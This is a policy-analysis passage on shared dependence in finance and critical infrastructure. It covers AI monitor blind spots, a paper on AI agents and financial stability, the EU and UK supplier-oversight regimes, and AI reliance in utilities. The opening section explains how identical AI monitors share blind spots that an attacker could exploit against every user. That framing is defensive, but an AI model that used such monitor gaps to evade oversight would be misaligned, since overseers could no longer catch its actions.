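An organisation could use AI to check every case, which would remove the need to sample. Adding more copies of the same monitor would then help less than it seems. Suppose an AI monitor has a blind spot that covers 5% of false instructions, and catches 80% of the others. One copy misses 24% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2). If *n* copies share the blind spot but otherwise make independent mistakes, together they miss

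0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ.

Three copies of the same model miss 5.8% and six miss 5.0%, and adding more copies never brings the rate below 5%. If three of the six are instead copies of another model with an unrelated blind spot of the same size, the six together miss only about 0.3%. Models from different developers are trained on much of the same data, so their blind spots probably overlap. If they shared half of their blind spots, at least 2.5% would still get through.

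These percentages are for false instructions that nobody designed to avoid detection. A planner who discovered the blind spot could exploit it every time, against every organisation that uses the same monitor.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) develop a much more general version of this argument for AI agents in finance. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They prove that when many agents share one underlying model, part of the risk remains no matter how many agents there are, and that monitors have a similar limit on what they can detect. They conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any one model before problems occur, because later monitoring can't remove this part of the risk.

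The paper's strongest result is that no amount of monitoring or intervention while the agents are running changes the chance of an irreversible disaster. This isn't surprising, because the result depends heavily on assuming that review can't intercept an irreversible action and that nothing the monitors do affects when such an action occurs.

The paper's assumptions fit some systems better than others. Fedwire payments are final, but a bank can hold an order before sending it, which gives a monitor time to stop it. The result is therefore a good argument for delaying irreversible actions, but a weaker one against monitoring in general. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how large the shared risk is at any real bank.

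Nagaraj and Lee also consider an attacker who can choose the target. A more widely used model becomes a better target if the prize grows with the number of agents that share the model but the cost of the attack doesn't. In practice the cost may rise too, as it probably does for large banks. Nagaraj and Lee find that each firm spends too little on prevention because some of the benefit goes to others, which gives regulators a reason to step in.

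### Rules for shared providers and software makers

European regulators have started to supervise some of the companies that many banks depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage their technology risks, test their resilience and report serious incidents. Firms must notify their regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it.

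DORA also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. They consider a supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in essential functions and how easily firms could replace it, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. These criteria are a better guide to chokepoints than market share alone.

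The authorities designated the first 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as a mix of large cloud companies, data centres, network operators and financial technology specialists. Regulators can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties.

A recommendation is weaker than an order, and several of the largest suppliers are American. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators may still have limited control over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries.

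The list doesn't include specialist AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 thought such developers were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable. A bank may unknowingly depend on one of these companies if software it buys from another supplier uses that company's model.

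The first year of incident reports shows why regulators care about suppliers. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per financial firm. Almost a third began with a failure at another organisation, such as a technology supplier or another financial firm. Each affected firm files its own report, so one failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports. The total is therefore closer to a measure of how widely failures spread than a count of separate failures.

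Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption to customers and payments. The European Supervisory Authorities take this as a sign that firms often detected and contained problems in time. They may be right, but the report does not compare these incidents with those from the years before DORA. It also leaves out about 15% of notified incidents because their final reports had not arrived by 5 February 2026, and these may include some of the hardest to resolve.

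The United Kingdom has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. Its rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. The first designations came into force on 13 July 2026 and cover European or British subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. The Authority oversees the designated suppliers jointly with the Bank of England and the Bank's banking supervisor.

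The four companies have to manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Regulators can also require them to rehearse their responses to failures, assess themselves and undergo outside reviews, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate cloud providers and the major AI providers by the end of the year.

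Under both regimes, each bank remains responsible for its own plans if a supplier fails. This matters because supervision might make a cloud company fail less often, but it doesn't provide an alternative for a bank that can't run without that company. Both regimes are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce failures, and neither covers public offices that process claims or comments.

Software makers come under a different law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, from home routers to accounting programs. Under the timetable in the 2024 act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The main duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally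 for at least five years.

The act could help with the problem of unpaid maintainers. It requires companies to take care over the open-source packages in the products they sell, which gives them a reason to pay for checks on those packages. Volunteers who earn nothing from a package are exempt from this duty. The early warnings also create a new risk because they describe flaws that many users haven't fixed, so the authorities that receive them will need to protect them.

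### Planning for AI in power and water

Electricity and water companies must decide how much to depend on a few outside suppliers, as banks have already done with cloud computing. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe to rely on. They propose applying established practices for managing risky technology before changing course becomes too expensive.

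They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. The comparison supports acting early, because operators replace control equipment slowly and a bad choice can last for decades. But AI models change much faster than control equipment, so detailed rules about today's models could soon be out of date. A requirement that a water company be able to run safely for a week without its AI tools would stay useful longer, because it doesn't depend on which model the company uses.

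Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. Data centres need electricity, water and communications, and the companies that supply these increasingly use AI. If a power company needed an AI service to restore electricity, and the service's data centre needed that electricity to run, neither could restart. Backup generators would help for a while. A restart procedure that staff can follow without the AI would remove the problem, if they practise it.

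The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, also calls for more attention to resilience. The coalition is an industry group concerned with the computers that control physical equipment. The paper's 18 recommendations follow four discussions with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and security. Some would help operators use AI to defend their control systems, which could add to the dependence that worries Pendleton and colleagues.

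The two aims are compatible if an AI tool can monitor a control system without being able to change it. If the tool fails, the operator loses its warnings but keeps control of the pumps. The drawback is that a person has to act on each warning, and an intrusion may be over before they do.

### When to hurry a repair

Defenders face the same conflict between speed and safety when they find a flaw, because a hasty repair can cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. Suppose that installing a fix immediately has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $1 million, and a day of testing would cut that risk to 0.5%. Testing saves an average of $15,000 in outage costs. If an attack through the flaw would cost $3 million, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack that day is below 0.5%.

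How urgently a flaw needs fixing can change within hours. A flaw that nobody else knows about may be safe to leave for a day, but one that attackers are already using probably isn't. Early warnings under the Cyber Resilience Act cover flaws that are already being exploited, so they could help if authorities pass them on quickly.

A company can often avoid choosing between the two by installing the fix on a few machines first. If 1% of machines receive it and crash within an hour, the company loses an hour and a small part of its service. For faults that take months to appear, like Microsoft's, the company needs a quick way to return to the previous version, and should test that method in advance.
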